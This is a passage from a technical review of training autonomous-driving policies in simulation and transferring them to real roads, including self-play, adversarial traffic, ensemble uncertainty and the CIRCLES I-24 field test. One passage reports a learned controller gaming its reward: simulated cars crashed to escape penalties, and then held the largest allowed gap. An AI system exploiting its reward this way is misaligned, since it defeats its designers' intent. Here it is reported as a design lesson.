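If 95% of following drivers are attentive and 5% are distracted, taking small gaps earns 8.5 on average and waiting earns 7.85. Average-case training therefore picks the policy of taking small gaps, which does badly with distracted drivers. Waiting is better on average only if more than about 7% of drivers are distracted.

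With the same two kinds of driver, worst-case training produces a policy that waits, whatever the percentage of each. But if the set also includes a driver who closes every gap, the worst result of waiting drops to −20, and the policy with the best worst case is to stay at the end of the ramp. This is true even if only one driver in a million behaves that way, because the objective depends on which drivers the developer includes and not on how common they are.

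### Combinations that independent draws miss

Real driving habits are correlated. Kesting and colleagues' aggressive driver wants to go fast, keeps a short time gap, and accelerates and brakes hard. If a simulator draws these four traits and the standstill gap independently from normal distributions, the chance that a driver is more than one standard deviation more aggressive than average on all five is $0.16^5$, or about 1 in 10,000. If drivers who were that aggressive on one trait were always that aggressive on the other four, the chance would be about 1 in 6.

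Varying each driver separately can also leave whole kinds of traffic out of training. In Lin and colleagues' randomized traffic, the time gap averages 1 s with a standard deviation of about 0.17 s, so about one car in nine keeps a gap of 0.8 s or less. But if each car's value is independent, the average over 20 cars has a standard deviation of only 0.04 s. A rush hour with an average gap of 0.8 s would practically never occur in training, even though training includes drivers like each one in it. A simulator can avoid this by first drawing an average gap for the whole stream and then varying individual drivers around it.

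Independent draws also create drivers who are very rare in reality, such as one who follows at half a second but never brakes harder than 3.5 m/s². From 25 m/s, this driver needs 89 m to stop, while an ego vehicle braking at 5.5 m/s² needs 57 m. The 32 m difference is more than the gap between them. Since the policy cannot observe how hard a follower will brake, it may learn to stay out of any lane with close followers, which would make it overcautious on a real road.

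### Self-play

In self-play, copies of one policy network drive all the cars, so nobody has to write rules for the traffic. At first the network's actions are close to random and the cars crash constantly. The simulator gives each car a destination and its own reward weights, such as a large or small penalty for collisions. The network receives these weights as an input, so it can drive cautiously in one car and aggressively in another. The learning algorithm updates the shared network from every car's experience, which changes all the traffic at once.

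In the notation above, $\xi$ now includes the policy's own parameters, so the training distribution changes along with the policy. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because better policies produce more competent traffic and harder interactions.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a simulator called Gigaflow, which runs 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each. Each car knows its own reward weights but not the other cars' weights or destinations. Some cars run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The simulator also adds noise to the cars' states and motion and hides some road users. Because most of the driving soon becomes routine, the algorithm discards up to 80% of the experience and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

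A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years, of driving on variations of eight synthetic maps. It takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The average speed works out to about 19 km/h, so this is city traffic.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training, and it beat the best earlier result on each. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed all of these collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the other Waymax collisions involved IDM cars that behaved badly, for example by swerving into the ego vehicle, or scenarios in which the ego vehicle overlapped another road user, usually a pedestrian, at the start.

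In these tests, the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax followed versions of the IDM, so human drivers supplied at most the cars' starting positions and paths. The researchers nevertheless describe the tests as driving among human traffic participants.

In a long simulated run, the policy averaged 17.5 years and over 3 million km between incidents. All the other drivers were copies of the same policy with reward weights that favoured safety, and the researchers had reduced the noise. The figure therefore shows how rarely such copies collide with one another and is not comparable with human crash rates on real roads.

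The test closest to highway driving used an obstruction that forced several highway lanes to merge into one. Cars from the left lane got through only some of the time after 3 million km of training. After 90 million km, all the cars merged reliably in 100 runs, but they were again all copies of the policy. The study included no real vehicle and largely left out perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to policies that learn from images, and reports that they transfer to real-world observations after light adaptation of their perception.

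### Whether self-play prepares a policy for human drivers

Many of self-play's successes come from games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that driving is probably different. In a merge, both drivers want to avoid a crash, and either order can work equally well as long as both drivers expect it. Copies of a policy may settle on one convention while human drivers use the other. When the policy then meets a human driver, both cars may go, or both may wait.

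In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found such a convention in city driving. They trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and then created 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that was supposed to yield. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the yield line from the policy changed the outcome only once. This convention is harmless when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to give way when the policy's car pulled out.

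The Tartu policies also relied too heavily on cooperation. In CARLA, the policy sometimes tried to pass a car while another was coming towards it. It and the oncoming car both stopped, and neither did anything to resolve the situation. In Waymax, the better of two Tartu policies collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's. But the Tartu network was a tenth of the size and was trained on only 57 years of simulated driving, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from scale.

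More self-play training does not always reduce collisions with other kinds of drivers. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps without varying the reward weights, and tested them during training in 1,000 difficult scenarios, mostly in dense city traffic. With a simple reward, at-fault collisions were close to zero when the other drivers were copies of the policy. When the other drivers followed IDM, these collisions were about ten times as frequent and did not fall steadily with more training.

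The overall scores in the same study are weaker evidence of overfitting. The self-play policy's score fell from 59.5 among copies of itself to 46.7 among IDM drivers (22%). But the score of a rule-based planner, which had not trained with either kind of driver, also fell, from 29.1 to 24.0 (17%). Much of the self-play policy's drop may therefore have occurred because the IDM traffic was harder in these scenarios. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's varied reward weights an effective way to improve transfer, but say the method needs huge training runs and a carefully chosen range of weights.

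Self-play is also not clearly better than training a single car in mixed traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compares the two on six closed-loop tests. In the self-play version, up to ten copies of the policy drove alongside the ego vehicle and four IDM cars. The average results were comparable, even though the self-play version trained for twice as many updates.

One way to teach a policy human conventions is to add a penalty for departing from human driving:

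$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi,\pi_{\text{human}})$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the policy and a model of human behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large learned traffic model as the human reference. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea with only 30 minutes of human driving, and training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. They report that the resulting policies coordinate with recorded human trajectories not used in training. Recorded drivers can't react to the policy, so this doesn't show how people would respond to it.

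### Adversarial drivers

Randomization and self-play produce dangerous situations only by chance. In adversarial training, a second algorithm controls one or more nearby cars and searches for behaviour that makes the policy fail. The policy then trains on the resulting situations. An unrestricted adversary can succeed just by ramming the ego vehicle, so developers need to keep its behaviour plausible.

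One option is to penalize behaviour that is unlikely among human drivers. Let $R(\tau)$ be the policy's return when the other driver behaves in way $\tau$, and let $p(\tau)$ be how often human drivers behave like that. The adversary chooses its own frequencies $q$ to solve

$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[R(\tau)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,e^{-R(\tau)/\beta}$$

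Suppose that 70% of human drivers yield to a merging car, 29.9% hold their speed and 0.1% ram it, and that the policy's returns in these cases are 1, 0 and −10. With $\beta = 5$, the adversary rams the car in 0.8% of runs, eight times the human rate. With $\beta = 1$, it does so in 97.5%, and the policy learns little about ordinary merging. Training therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, and the human probabilities $p$ are hardest to estimate for the rare behaviour that the adversary favours.

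Developers can also require that the ego vehicle be able to avoid the crash. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a teacher policy learns to create scenarios that are challenging but solvable for a student policy. If a car cuts in 12 m ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, the ego vehicle can avoid it by braking at 4.2 m/s². If the gap is 5 m, it would have to brake at 10 m/s², slightly more than tyres can achieve on a dry road. Training on many cases like the second could teach the policy to avoid driving near other cars at all.

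### Widening the range where networks disagree

A narrow range of parameters may miss real conditions, while a wide one slows training and can make the policy overcautious. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) decide how far to widen the range using an ensemble of several networks, all trained to estimate $Q(s,a)$.

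On simulated data from the current range, the networks learn accurate estimates. On data from a slightly wider range, an extra term in the training loss pushes each network's estimate away from its usual target, so the networks disagree more about unfamiliar conditions. The researchers then apply the networks to recordings from the real system and calculate the variance of their estimates:

$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

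$N$ is the number of networks and $\bar Q$ is their average estimate. If the variance is above a threshold, the researchers widen the range, continue training and check again. Once the variance falls below the threshold, they consider the policy ready for use.

They tried this on a four-legged robot, using ten recordings of the robot under a safe default controller. A policy trained with added masses from −1 to 1 kg failed the check. A policy trained with a wider range of −3 to 3 kg passed, so they did not need the simulator's default range of −5 to 5 kg. The robot then completed 60-second walks on three surfaces, and it could also carry a 3 kg load. These trials used only the policy that had passed, so they do not show that the rejected one would have failed. In simulation, however, lower disagreement correlated with higher returns.

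For a highway policy, the recordings could come from a human driving the car on the intended road. But Danesh and colleagues did not test the method on driving, and they widened only one parameter at a time, which could miss driving habits that occur together.

### Adapting to an unfamiliar vehicle

Developers can randomize the ego vehicle as well as the traffic. Sisask and colleagues multiplied each car's steering and acceleration commands by factors between 0.9 and 1.1 that the policy could not observe. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

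A policy that has no information about its vehicle has to choose actions that are acceptable for every vehicle in the range. It can do better if it infers the vehicle's properties from recent experience. For example, if it commands braking at 4 m/s² and the car slows at 3.2 m/s², it can start braking earlier next time.

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, tested this idea in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They trained a single policy on about 400 car models and tested it on about 100 others, chosen for having the most unusual mass, size, drive type and other properties.

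During training, an expert network receives the car's properties and summarizes them as a list of numbers, $z$. A second network receives only the recent observations and actions and learns to produce an estimate of $z$, called $\hat z$, by minimizing the average of $(z - \hat z)^2$. In the test, the policy uses $\hat z$ without receiving the car's properties. SPARC trains the two networks together, while an older method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains them one after the other. The table shows the percentage of unseen cars that completed a lap.

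| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Recent history as an extra input | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| True car properties as an extra input | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC did best overall, but its lead over RMA on Grand Valley is within the variation between the three training runs. The policy given the true properties completed laps with over 99% of familiar cars on every track, but on two tracks it did worst with unseen cars, probably because an unusual car's properties are themselves out-of-distribution inputs.

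In another experiment, Grooten and colleagues varied one car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training and between 50% and 150% in the test. SPARC completed a lap in 99.9% of the unfamiliar settings. The policy with only the current observation did so in 98.8%, so randomization alone worked nearly as well here.

The study did not use a physical vehicle, and it measured laps rather than how the cars behaved in traffic. Another driver's habits would also be harder to infer than a car's mass. Mass affects every manoeuvre, so a policy can partly infer it from a few seconds of driving, but a follower's reluctance to brake may show only after the ego vehicle has moved into the lane.

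### Situations outside the simulator's range

Better training in simulation reduces failures in the situations that the simulator can produce. If a fraction $q$ of real situations lies outside that range, the overall failure rate is

$$f = (1-q)\,f_{\text{in}} + q\,f_{\text{out}}$$

where $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the failure rates inside and outside the range. Even 1.6 billion km of simulated driving provides no estimate of $q$ or $f_{\text{out}}$. If one real situation in 10,000 is outside the range and the policy fails in 10% of those, it fails in one situation in 100,000 even if it never fails inside the range.

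Widening the existing ranges may not reduce $q$ much either, because varying time gaps, reward weights and vehicle masses can't produce a hazard the simulator lacks, such as a ladder in the lane. Developers can add a ladder once they have thought of it or a car has encountered one, but they can't find out what else is missing by running the simulator more.

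## Highway policies moved from simulation to real vehicles

Once a policy runs in a physical car, it can meet conditions that its simulator lacks. In November 2022, the CIRCLES project tested a learned policy in a fleet of cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, called the test the largest experiment yet with automated vehicles on an open highway.

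The policy influenced only a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, while a human driver steered. The policy's purpose was to weaken stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic slows or stops and then starts again for no visible reason.

A traffic wave grows when each driver brakes a little harder than the driver in front. If 24 drivers in a row each enlarge a dip in speed by 3%, a dip of 1 m/s grows to about 2 m/s by the last car. A car that has left a larger gap can brake more gently and let the gap shrink, so the drivers behind it slow down less.

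### A one-lane simulator with a recorded leader

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project trained such policies. The researchers simulated a single lane because a full simulation of the highway would have run slowly and needed careful fitting. The first car repeats the speeds of a real drive on I-24. The second uses the learned policy, and the 24 behind it use the IDM. The researchers chose IDM parameters that make waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s.

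Log replay is less of a problem here than in the tests described earlier, because the replayed car is ahead of the policy's car, and drivers seldom adjust their speed to the car behind them. The 24 cars behind the policy's car do react to it.

The researchers trained the policy on four recorded drives with waves between low and high speeds. They left out free-flowing traffic, which has no waves to smooth. Each drive lasted about 8 to 20 minutes, and each training run used a random 50-second piece of one. The policy learned from at most 80 minutes of a leader's driving, all recorded on the highway where the project planned to use the policy.

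The policy receives its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. It also receives target speeds for its current position and for points 200, 500 and 1,000 m ahead. A separate program, the speed planner, calculates these targets from commercial traffic data that arrive about three minutes late. In that time, a traffic wave moving backwards along the road at 5 m/s would travel 900 m. The researchers kept the original delay in the traffic data used for training so that the policy could not learn to depend on up-to-date information.

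The output is an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². The reward is

$$-\left(w_1 F + w_2 a^2 + w_3 P + w_4\, h/v\right)$$

where $F$ is the average fuel consumption at that moment of 25 cars (the policy's car and the 24 behind it), $a$ is the acceleration, $h$ is the gap, $v$ is the speed, and $w_1$ to $w_4$ are fixed weights. $P$ is 1 if the gap is outside set limits and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages long time gaps and applies only above 1 m/s and with a gap of more than 10 m.

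Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that simpler rewards had failed in the simulator. When the reward penalized only the car's own fuel use and acceleration, simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties. Adding a point for every time step and a penalty for gaps outside the limits did not stop the crashes, and most of the resulting policies made fuel economy worse. The crashes stopped once the researchers included the fuel used by the cars behind in the reward and trained over longer periods. The policy then kept the largest gap it was allowed, so they added the reward's last term.

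A hand-written rule overrides the policy and brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the gap falls to

$$h^{\min} = 6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

If both cars travel at 25 m/s, this limit is 26 m. If the car ahead is stationary, it is 176 m, and braking from 25 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 104 m. So the rule would stop the car in time even if the network had never encountered a stationary vehicle, as long as the sensors detected the vehicle far enough away.

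### Simulated savings with and without lane changes

The researchers then simulated 200 cars behind six recorded drives that they had not used in training. Eight of the cars, or 4%, used the policy. In some tests, other cars could cut in or leave the lane, following a lane-change model fitted to data from I-24. The policy had never trained with lane changes. The table shows how much the average miles per gallon of all the cars rose compared with traffic made up entirely of IDM drivers.

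| Recorded drive | Without lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many stop-and-go waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

Lane changes halved the gain on the fifth drive, probably because other cars moved into the gaps the policy had opened. The gain rose on the first two drives. The losses don't show that unfamiliarity was the cause, because filled gaps also make traffic waves harder to smooth.

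Lichtlé and colleagues say energy use fell by over 15% on the sixth drive, but a 15.4% rise in miles per gallon is a 13.3% reduction in fuel per mile. The number of cars getting through also fell by 5%. The comparison also depends on the IDM drivers, whose parameters the researchers had set to produce growing waves.

The project also trained a policy by imitation. Human drivers help to cause the waves, so the policy instead imitated a control program that had real-time traffic information for the road ahead. The policy itself could use only what its own car measured. Because a program can supply the right action in any state at any time, using one as the expert removes the main obstacle to using DAgger with recorded traffic. Jang and colleagues report that in ten simulated scenarios, the expert program saved 16.6% of energy on average and the policy saved 14.5%. The project did not use this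 policy in the large road test.

### Cruise-control settings instead of accelerations

Some of the same researchers had tried transferring a policy from simulation to a physical road network in 2019, on a much smaller scale. They trained the policy on a simulated roundabout, adding a little noise to its sensor readings, then used it directly on a toy road network. The noise should keep a policy from depending on exact measurements, but a toy roundabout doesn't involve highway speeds or long stopping distances.

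The team also drove four cars with learned policies on I-24 before the large test there. In the simulator, they replayed the recorded motion of these cars and the cars ahead of them, and concluded that the reality gap was small. This kind of replay can check how the simulated car behaves, but the simulator still uses the IDM to produce the reactions of the drivers behind it.

For the large test, the team changed what the policy controls. Only a few cars could have carried out its accelerations directly, but nearly 100 could accept commands through their adaptive cruise control (ACC), the built-in system that holds a chosen speed and slows down behind other cars. The new policy chooses the maximum speed and the time gap to the car ahead (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), which a driver would normally set with buttons. The Nissan Rogue's ACC then determines the acceleration.

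The team also removed the distance to the car ahead from the policy's input so that the policy would suit as many types of car as possible. The policy receives only a signal indicating whether there is a vehicle within about 80 m. The ACC still measures the distance and uses it to brake.

The controller consists of two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph (27 m/s) and one for higher speeds. Jang and colleagues simulated each network alone and the two together, with 4% of the cars automated. These are the results with one of two versions of the speed planner:

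| Simulated traffic | IDM drivers only | Low-speed network | High-speed network | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg, 11.6 mph | 36.6 mpg, 12.6 mph | 33.9 mpg, 12.0 mph | 34.6 mpg, 12.7 mph |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 mpg, 40.1 mph | 49.4 mpg, 39.3 mph | 36.9 mpg, 40.3 mph | 49.2 mpg, 39.2 mph |
| Free flow | 36.9 mpg, 71.9 mph | 52.3 mpg, 47.3 mph | 36.8 mpg, 72.2 mph | 36.8 mpg, 72.2 mph |

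In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network alone reduced the average speed of all the cars by about a third. This saved fuel, but no highway operator would want traffic slowed that much. A simple hand-written rule that switches networks at 60 mph avoids the problem. The combination lost most of the fuel savings at the bottleneck but kept nearly all of them in the stop-and-go wave.

Further rules limited the speed setting on the road. If the network's output is $a$ and the car's average speed over the last second is $\bar v$, both in mph, the setting $s$ is

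$$s = \min\Big(\max\big(\min(\max(a,\ \bar v-15),\ \bar v+5),\ 20\big),\ 73\Big)$$

At 56 mph (25 m/s), the network can therefore choose a speed setting between 41 and 61 mph. At 15 mph or less, as in the slowest part of a wave, the formula always gives 20 mph, so the network can change only the gap setting.

The team added these limits for comfort after driver feedback, but the limits also reduce the harm a bad output can do. If an unfamiliar input made the network output 73 mph in traffic moving at 30 mph, the setting would rise only to 35 mph, and the ACC would still slow down for a car ahead. Because of these safeguards, uneventful driving in the test would not show that the network itself had handled unfamiliar traffic well.

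### Faults during the test week

Before the test, engineers checked that the network produced the same outputs from the same inputs in the car's software as in its original form. They also found and fixed many faults in test drives. More faults appeared during the week of the test, according to the day-by-day record by Jang and colleagues.

| Day in November 2022 | Nissans using the learned controller | Faults |
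|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | 5, while more than 80 others used ordinary ACC | Slow response from the ACC; missing or default target speeds; unreliable detection of direction; a setting of 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday 15 | 8 in a trial; bad weather kept the main fleet away | None listed |
| Wednesday 16 | More than 80, plus 10 in a trial | Some eastbound locations identified as westbound; speed-planner server offline for about 10 minutes |
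| Thursday 17 | More than 80, plus 10 in a trial | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday 18 | 100 | None listed |

The figure for Friday may be a little high. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 overview of the experiment, describes the 100 vehicles as a mixed fleet, and Jang and colleagues mention that a group of Toyotas used a different controller.

The policy was meant to operate only westbound, towards the morning congestion, so the software had to detect the car's direction of travel. At first, it compared the latest two satellite positions to see whether the car's latitude was increasing. This worked while the car was moving, but when the car stood still, small errors in the readings could make it appear to move the other way. The check therefore tended to fail in standstill traffic, where the team wanted the controller to work. The final version compared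 the car's position with a map of the westbound road and took a vote over the last ten comparisons.

Acceleration is known in the simulator, but the team could not read it directly from the real cars' internal network. The software instead calculated it from speeds measured 0.1 s apart and averaged four successive results, which reduces noise but adds a delay of about 0.2 s.

These faults came from sensors, delays and software. Most of them could not have appeared in the one-lane simulator, which had no opposite carriageway or remote server. Missing target speeds also gave the network inputs that may have been rare or absent in training. The daily record does not show how these inputs changed the network's outputs, so it is not evidence that the policy failed because of distribution shift.

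The road and traffic also differed from those in training. The highway had four or five lanes instead of one. Automated cars made up 4% of the cars in the simulator but about 1% of the data points recorded on the road. The 1% figure includes both directions and hours when few test cars were out, so their share was higher in the westbound morning peak.

### Measuring the effect on real traffic

Cameras on poles recorded a 4.2-mile stretch of I-24 from 6 to 10 a.m. each day. Software extracted about 600,000 vehicle trajectories every morning, and a model estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. The average trajectory lasted only 18 seconds and covered 311 m, partly because the software lost track of vehicles at bridges and between cameras.

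Jang and colleagues could not observe how the same morning's traffic would have moved without the automated cars, so they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest car with an active controller. They used data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption was lower close behind such a car than further back. They call these findings preliminary.

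Average speed was also lower close behind the automated cars, which complicates the fuel result. The analysis used fuel consumption at each moment, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a car that drives 10% slower and uses 5% less fuel per second uses about 6% more per kilometre.

Distance behind an automated car is also related to congestion. Suppose one car in 50 in a lane is automated. With 60 cars per kilometre, automated cars are on average 833 m apart, so about 36% of the lane lies within 300 m behind one. With 15 cars per kilometre, the share is 9%. Measurements made close behind an automated car would therefore come disproportionately from dense, slow traffic, even if the policy had no effect. Repeating the analysis with randomly chosen ordinary cars in place of the automated ones would show how large this bias is.

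One of the comparisons reduces the problem by including only speeds below 23 m/s. For an hour on Friday morning, the researchers measured the joint spread of speed and acceleration using the determinant of their covariance matrix. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind an automated car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind. The area covered by the distribution is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller close behind the automated cars. This is consistent with the automated cars smoothing traffic, but speeds below 23 m/s still include both stopped and fast-moving traffic, so differences in density could explain some of the reduction.

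Comparisons between days are weaker evidence. On Tuesday, when the main fleet stayed off the road, speeds formed two clear groups at about 10 and 30 m/s, as expected in stop-and-go traffic. On Friday, the groups were much less distinct. However, Tuesday's weather was bad, and traffic on I-24 varies so much from day to day that Jang and colleagues reject such comparisons as a way to measure the effect on energy use.

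## Disagreement between models as a sign of unfamiliar traffic

In the Interstate 24 test, hand-written limits bounded the learned controller's speed settings, whatever the input. The network itself did not flag inputs unlike those in training. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, passes the results through fixed functions and returns numbers, and it does this for a faulty reading or a stationary car just as it does for ordinary traffic. In a scene unlike any in its training, a deep Q-network may still estimate a return of 91 for keeping its speed and 84 for braking, and the seven-point gap doesn't measure how reliable either estimate is.

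One way to get a warning of unfamiliar traffic is to compare the estimates of an ensemble of networks while the car drives. Henaff and colleagues used the networks' disagreement only in training.

### Why the networks agree in familiar traffic

A very simple value estimate shows the principle:

$$Q(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose a model's estimate is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ describes ordinary traffic and $x_2$ is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead and 0 otherwise. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input. If no stationary car appears in training, $x_2$ is always 0 and $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. Several models trained this way will learn the same $w_1$ and agree in ordinary traffic. When a stationary car appears, each model adds its own $w_2$, and their estimates differ.

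Real networks have many thousands of weights, and many different settings of those weights fit the training data about equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) attributes the disagreement in an ensemble to each network ending training with a different one of these settings. But a network's output for an unfamiliar scene also depends on weights that training changed, and similar networks may extend what they have learned in similar ways, so they may still agree.

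Researchers differ on how much extra variety an ensemble needs. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) trains its networks on the same driving experience from different random starting weights. It describes this variation as sufficient but notes that different data samples could strengthen the signal. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) gives each network a different data sample because the uncertainty estimate can become invalid if the networks converge to similar solutions.

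### Random priors and separate experience

The truck policy of Hoel and colleagues uses both different data and a second source of variety, a randomized prior function. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed this addition in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), mainly to help a learning algorithm explore. Network $k$ estimates the value of action $a$ in state $s$ as

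$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

Both $f_k$ and $p_k$ are neural networks of the same design. Training adjusts the parameters of $f_k$ but leaves those of $p_k$ at their random starting values, so $p_k$ is a fixed, arbitrary function that differs for each $k$. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of $p_k$.

In familiar states, $f_k$ learns to cancel the prior. If the correct value is 90 and the weighted priors of two networks are 30 and −10, their trained parts learn to return 60 and 100. If the priors change to −20 and 25 in an unfamiliar state while the trained parts still return 60 and 100, the estimates become 40 and 125.

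The truck experiment used ten networks and a $\beta$ of 50. In each training episode, one network chosen at random drove the truck. The algorithm added each second of experience to each network's training data with probability 0.5. If an event happens only once, about five of the ten networks can learn from it. If it happens a hundred times, each network gets about fifty examples, and their estimates can converge.

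After training, the policy measures disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\mathrm{SD}_k\big[Q_k(s,a)\big]}{\mathrm{mean}_k\big[Q_k(s,a)\big]}$$

It then chooses the action with the highest mean estimate among those whose $c_v$ is below a threshold. If no action passes, it falls back to staying in lane and braking at 4 m/s².

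The truck earns at most 1 point per second, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. For a mean estimate of 90, a $c_v$ threshold of 0.02 allows a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points. If nine networks predict 90 and the tenth predicts an immediate crash, worth about −10, the mean is 80, the standard deviation is 30 and $c_v$ is 0.375, so one network with a very different estimate is enough to rule out an action.

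### The truck in familiar and unfamiliar traffic

Each training episode lasted up to 100 seconds and began with 25 cars around the truck, the slower ones ahead of it and the faster ones behind. After every 50,000 training steps, the ensemble and an ordinary deep Q-network drove the same 100 test episodes in similar traffic. Both soon learned to avoid all collisions in these tests, although the single network had occasional collisions later in training. The ensemble earned a slightly higher return and varied less between ten training runs. It took 72 hours to train, twice as long as the single network.

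After about four million steps, the $c_v$ of the chosen action settled near 0.01 with little spread, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. They then put the trained policy into situations it had never encountered. With an oncoming vehicle on the one-way highway, $c_v$ was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

In the test with the stationary car, the truck started at 25 m/s in the rightmost lane, 300 m behind the car, and slower vehicles in the centre lane prevented a lane change. The truck could observe vehicles up to 200 m away, so the car came into view after four seconds. Stopping from speed $v$ at deceleration $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$. From 25 m/s, that is 312 m at 1 m/s² and 78 m at 4 m/s². Braking at 1 m/s² from the moment the car appeared would have led to a collision at 15 m/s.

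Braking hard within 4.9 seconds of the car's appearance would have stopped the truck in time. The single network did brake, but too late. In training, the slowest cars had a desired speed of 15 m/s, and a truck driving at 25 m/s can slow to that speed by decelerating at 1 m/s² while closing the gap by only 50 m. The network may have learned to start braking at distances that were sufficient for such cars.

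Averaging ten networks did not solve this problem. While the car was far away, the ensemble also gave its highest estimate to keeping the truck's speed, and following that estimate would have caused a crash. But $c_v$ exceeded the threshold as soon as the car came within range, so the policy braked hard and avoided the crash. Braking continuously at 4 m/s² from that point would stop the truck about 120 m short of the car. Steady braking at 1.6 m/s² would have been enough, but the policy could not choose that value.

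In the last test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s while a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. If the truck is driving at 25 m/s, the car closes a gap of 200 m, the full observation range, in under seven seconds. The truck's lane change takes four seconds and cannot be aborted. The single network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also rated changing lanes highest, but the $c_v$ for that action was above 0.025. Staying in lane and braking at 1 m/s² had a $c_v$ of about 0.015, so the policy chose this action and changed lanes after the car had passed.

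### How much the truck tests establish

The uncertainty for the lane change was only about 25% above the threshold of 0.02. If $c_v$ is typically 0.025 in such a scene and the estimates are roughly normally distributed, nearly a quarter of ensembles of ten would by chance give a value below 0.02 and allow the lane change. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025) also notes that random starting weights make such estimates fluctuate. The truck tests in unfamiliar traffic used only one trained ensemble.

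The study also covered few situations, and all of those described in detail were dangerous. It gives no false-alarm rate for situations that are unfamiliar but harmless, such as a stationary car on the hard shoulder or a speeding car two lanes away. The models in an ensemble may disagree as strongly about these as about dangerous ones. The researchers also did not apply the rule in the 100 familiar episodes. If it interfered with 1% of decisions there, it would do so every 100 seconds on average. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that frequent emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions.

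The three situations were also easy to recognize, because a simple check of the input range would have flagged all of them. The network receives each vehicle's speed relative to the truck, divided by 20 m/s so that the input normally stays between −1 and 1. For a truck at 25 m/s, a stationary car gives −1.25, a car at 55 m/s gives 1.5 and an oncoming car at 25 m/s gives −2.5. A harder test would be an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as dense traffic in which every driver keeps a short gap.

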